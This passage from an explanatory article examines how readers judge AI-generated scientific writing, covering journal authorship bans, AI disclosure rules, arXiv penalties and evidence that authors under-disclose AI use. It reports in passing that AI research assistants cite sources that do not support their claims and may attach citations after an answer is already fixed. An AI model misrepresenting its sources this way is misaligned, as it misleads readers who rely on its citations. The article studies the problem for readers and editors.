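| Answer, explanation and sources | 68 | 8 | 11% |

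With explanations alone, the reader accepts more true claims, which a developer could present as a success, but a larger share of the claims she accepts is false. Sources help in this example because they let her reject five more of the false claims, but they will help less if she does not open them. Many sources that AI research assistants cite do not support the claim, and their presence alone can reassure readers. The NASA researchers who tried PaperTrail reported lower trust when they saw the evidence for each claim, but they did not edit the text more.

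Even a novice can notice when an explanation contradicts itself. If a generated review stated that 42 of 200 patients relapsed on a drug, which is 21%, and later gave the rate as 25%, a reader could catch the mistake without knowing any medicine. If the review exaggerated consistently, there would be no contradiction for that reader to notice.

Readers cannot make up for this by being stricter with text that sounds generated, because they are poor at recognising generated text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) discusses an early experiment in which Catherine Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write medical abstracts from only a title and a journal's style. Reviewers who knew that some abstracts were generated recognised 68% of them and wrongly suspected 14% of the real ones. The quality of generated writing has improved a lot since then.

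### Why journals refuse to list a model as an author

Since readers cannot rely on style to catch errors, journals try to make authors responsible for what they submit. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) describe a general consensus that a language model cannot be an author, because nobody can hold it accountable for a paper's accuracy and integrity. This consensus is the practical counterpart of Koskinen's argument about responsibility.

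The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, gave further reasons in a 2023 statement: a program is not a legal person, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, likewise excludes chatbots from authorship and holds human authors responsible for everything they submit. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara stressed that this responsibility includes the references.

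Disclosure rules are less uniform. The ICMJE asks authors to report AI assistance in the cover letter and in the paper, in the acknowledgements for help with writing and in the methods section for help with analysis. COPE wants authors to name the tool and explain how they used it. Some large publishers exempt minor uses. Springer Nature has not required a statement for AI-assisted copy editing, and Elsevier has made an exception for basic grammar and spelling checks. Under such rules, a paper without a statement may still contain many sentences that a model rephrased, and rephrasing alone can change what a sentence claims, for example by turning "reduced" into "reduces".

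Scientists disagree about whether language models need special rules. In Binz and colleagues' paper, one group compares a model to a research assistant who does good work but makes mistakes, and argues that the existing duty to check sources and describe methods is enough. They disclose that GPT-4 wrote the first draft of their contribution from their meeting notes. Another group, including the linguist Emily Bender, objects that using a model to generate a literature review violates the norms of scholarly citation, because the model writes the claims first and then predicts which citations might go with them, so the claims do not come from the papers. This description is less accurate for assistants that retrieve papers before they write, although Wallat and colleagues showed that a model may attach a citation after the answer is already determined.

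Penalties are becoming stricter. Kleinert told 林 that *The Lancet* rejects a paper with inappropriate fabricated references or undeclared misuse of AI, even if the acceptance process has already begun. If a problem is widespread, the journal may also contact the authors' institution. The preprint server arXiv tightened its sanctions in 2026, and researchers who submit manuscripts with unchecked model output now risk a one-year ban, according to The Decoder.

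The arXiv penalty is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose chatbot use, because an editor usually cannot prove that an author used a chatbot but can often prove that a reference does not exist. An author who leaves such a reference in the manuscript has not checked it, whether or not a chatbot wrote it. A summary that overstates the results of a real trial rarely leaves such clear evidence, so such a penalty will do less to prevent it.

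### Does disclosure help a reader judge a claim?

The case for disclosure is that other scientists can criticise a method only if they know about it. If authors report that a model extracted relapse counts from 60 abstracts, a reader can ask which version they used and whether anyone checked a sample against the full papers, and can also repeat the extraction. Authors who use a model for an analysis or a literature search should say so where they describe the rest of the method.

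There is much weaker evidence that a general statement helps her judge a particular sentence. She cannot tell from "The authors used ChatGPT to improve readability" whether the 30% came from the trial report or from the model. The experiments by Steyvers and Kim suggest that readers judge better when they get information about the specific answer, such as its uncertainty or the source that supports it. Neither experiment tested the statements that journals require.

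A paper without an AI disclosure statement may still contain generated text, because many authors do not comply with disclosure rules. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detection program on manuscripts submitted to its journals. It flagged text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024 as probably generated, yet fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. If 230 of 1,000 papers contained generated text and 57 of those declared it, 173 of the 943 papers without a statement, or about 18%, would still contain such text.

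Authors also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The examples included professors, analysts and investment funds. The experiments measured trust in people and did not test whether the lower trust was deserved. If readers of research react the same way, an author who checks every figure and discloses using AI may be trusted less than one who checks nothing and doesn't disclose it.

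A more useful statement for the Drug X review would be that a model drafted the section on relapse and two of the authors compared every figure in it with the full trial reports. This would give the reader a reason to believe the 30% and identify people who can answer for it. The authors could make the statement without having checked the figures, so the reader might still look up one or two of the trials. If the first report she opens gives 20%, she has reason to doubt both the figure and the statement.
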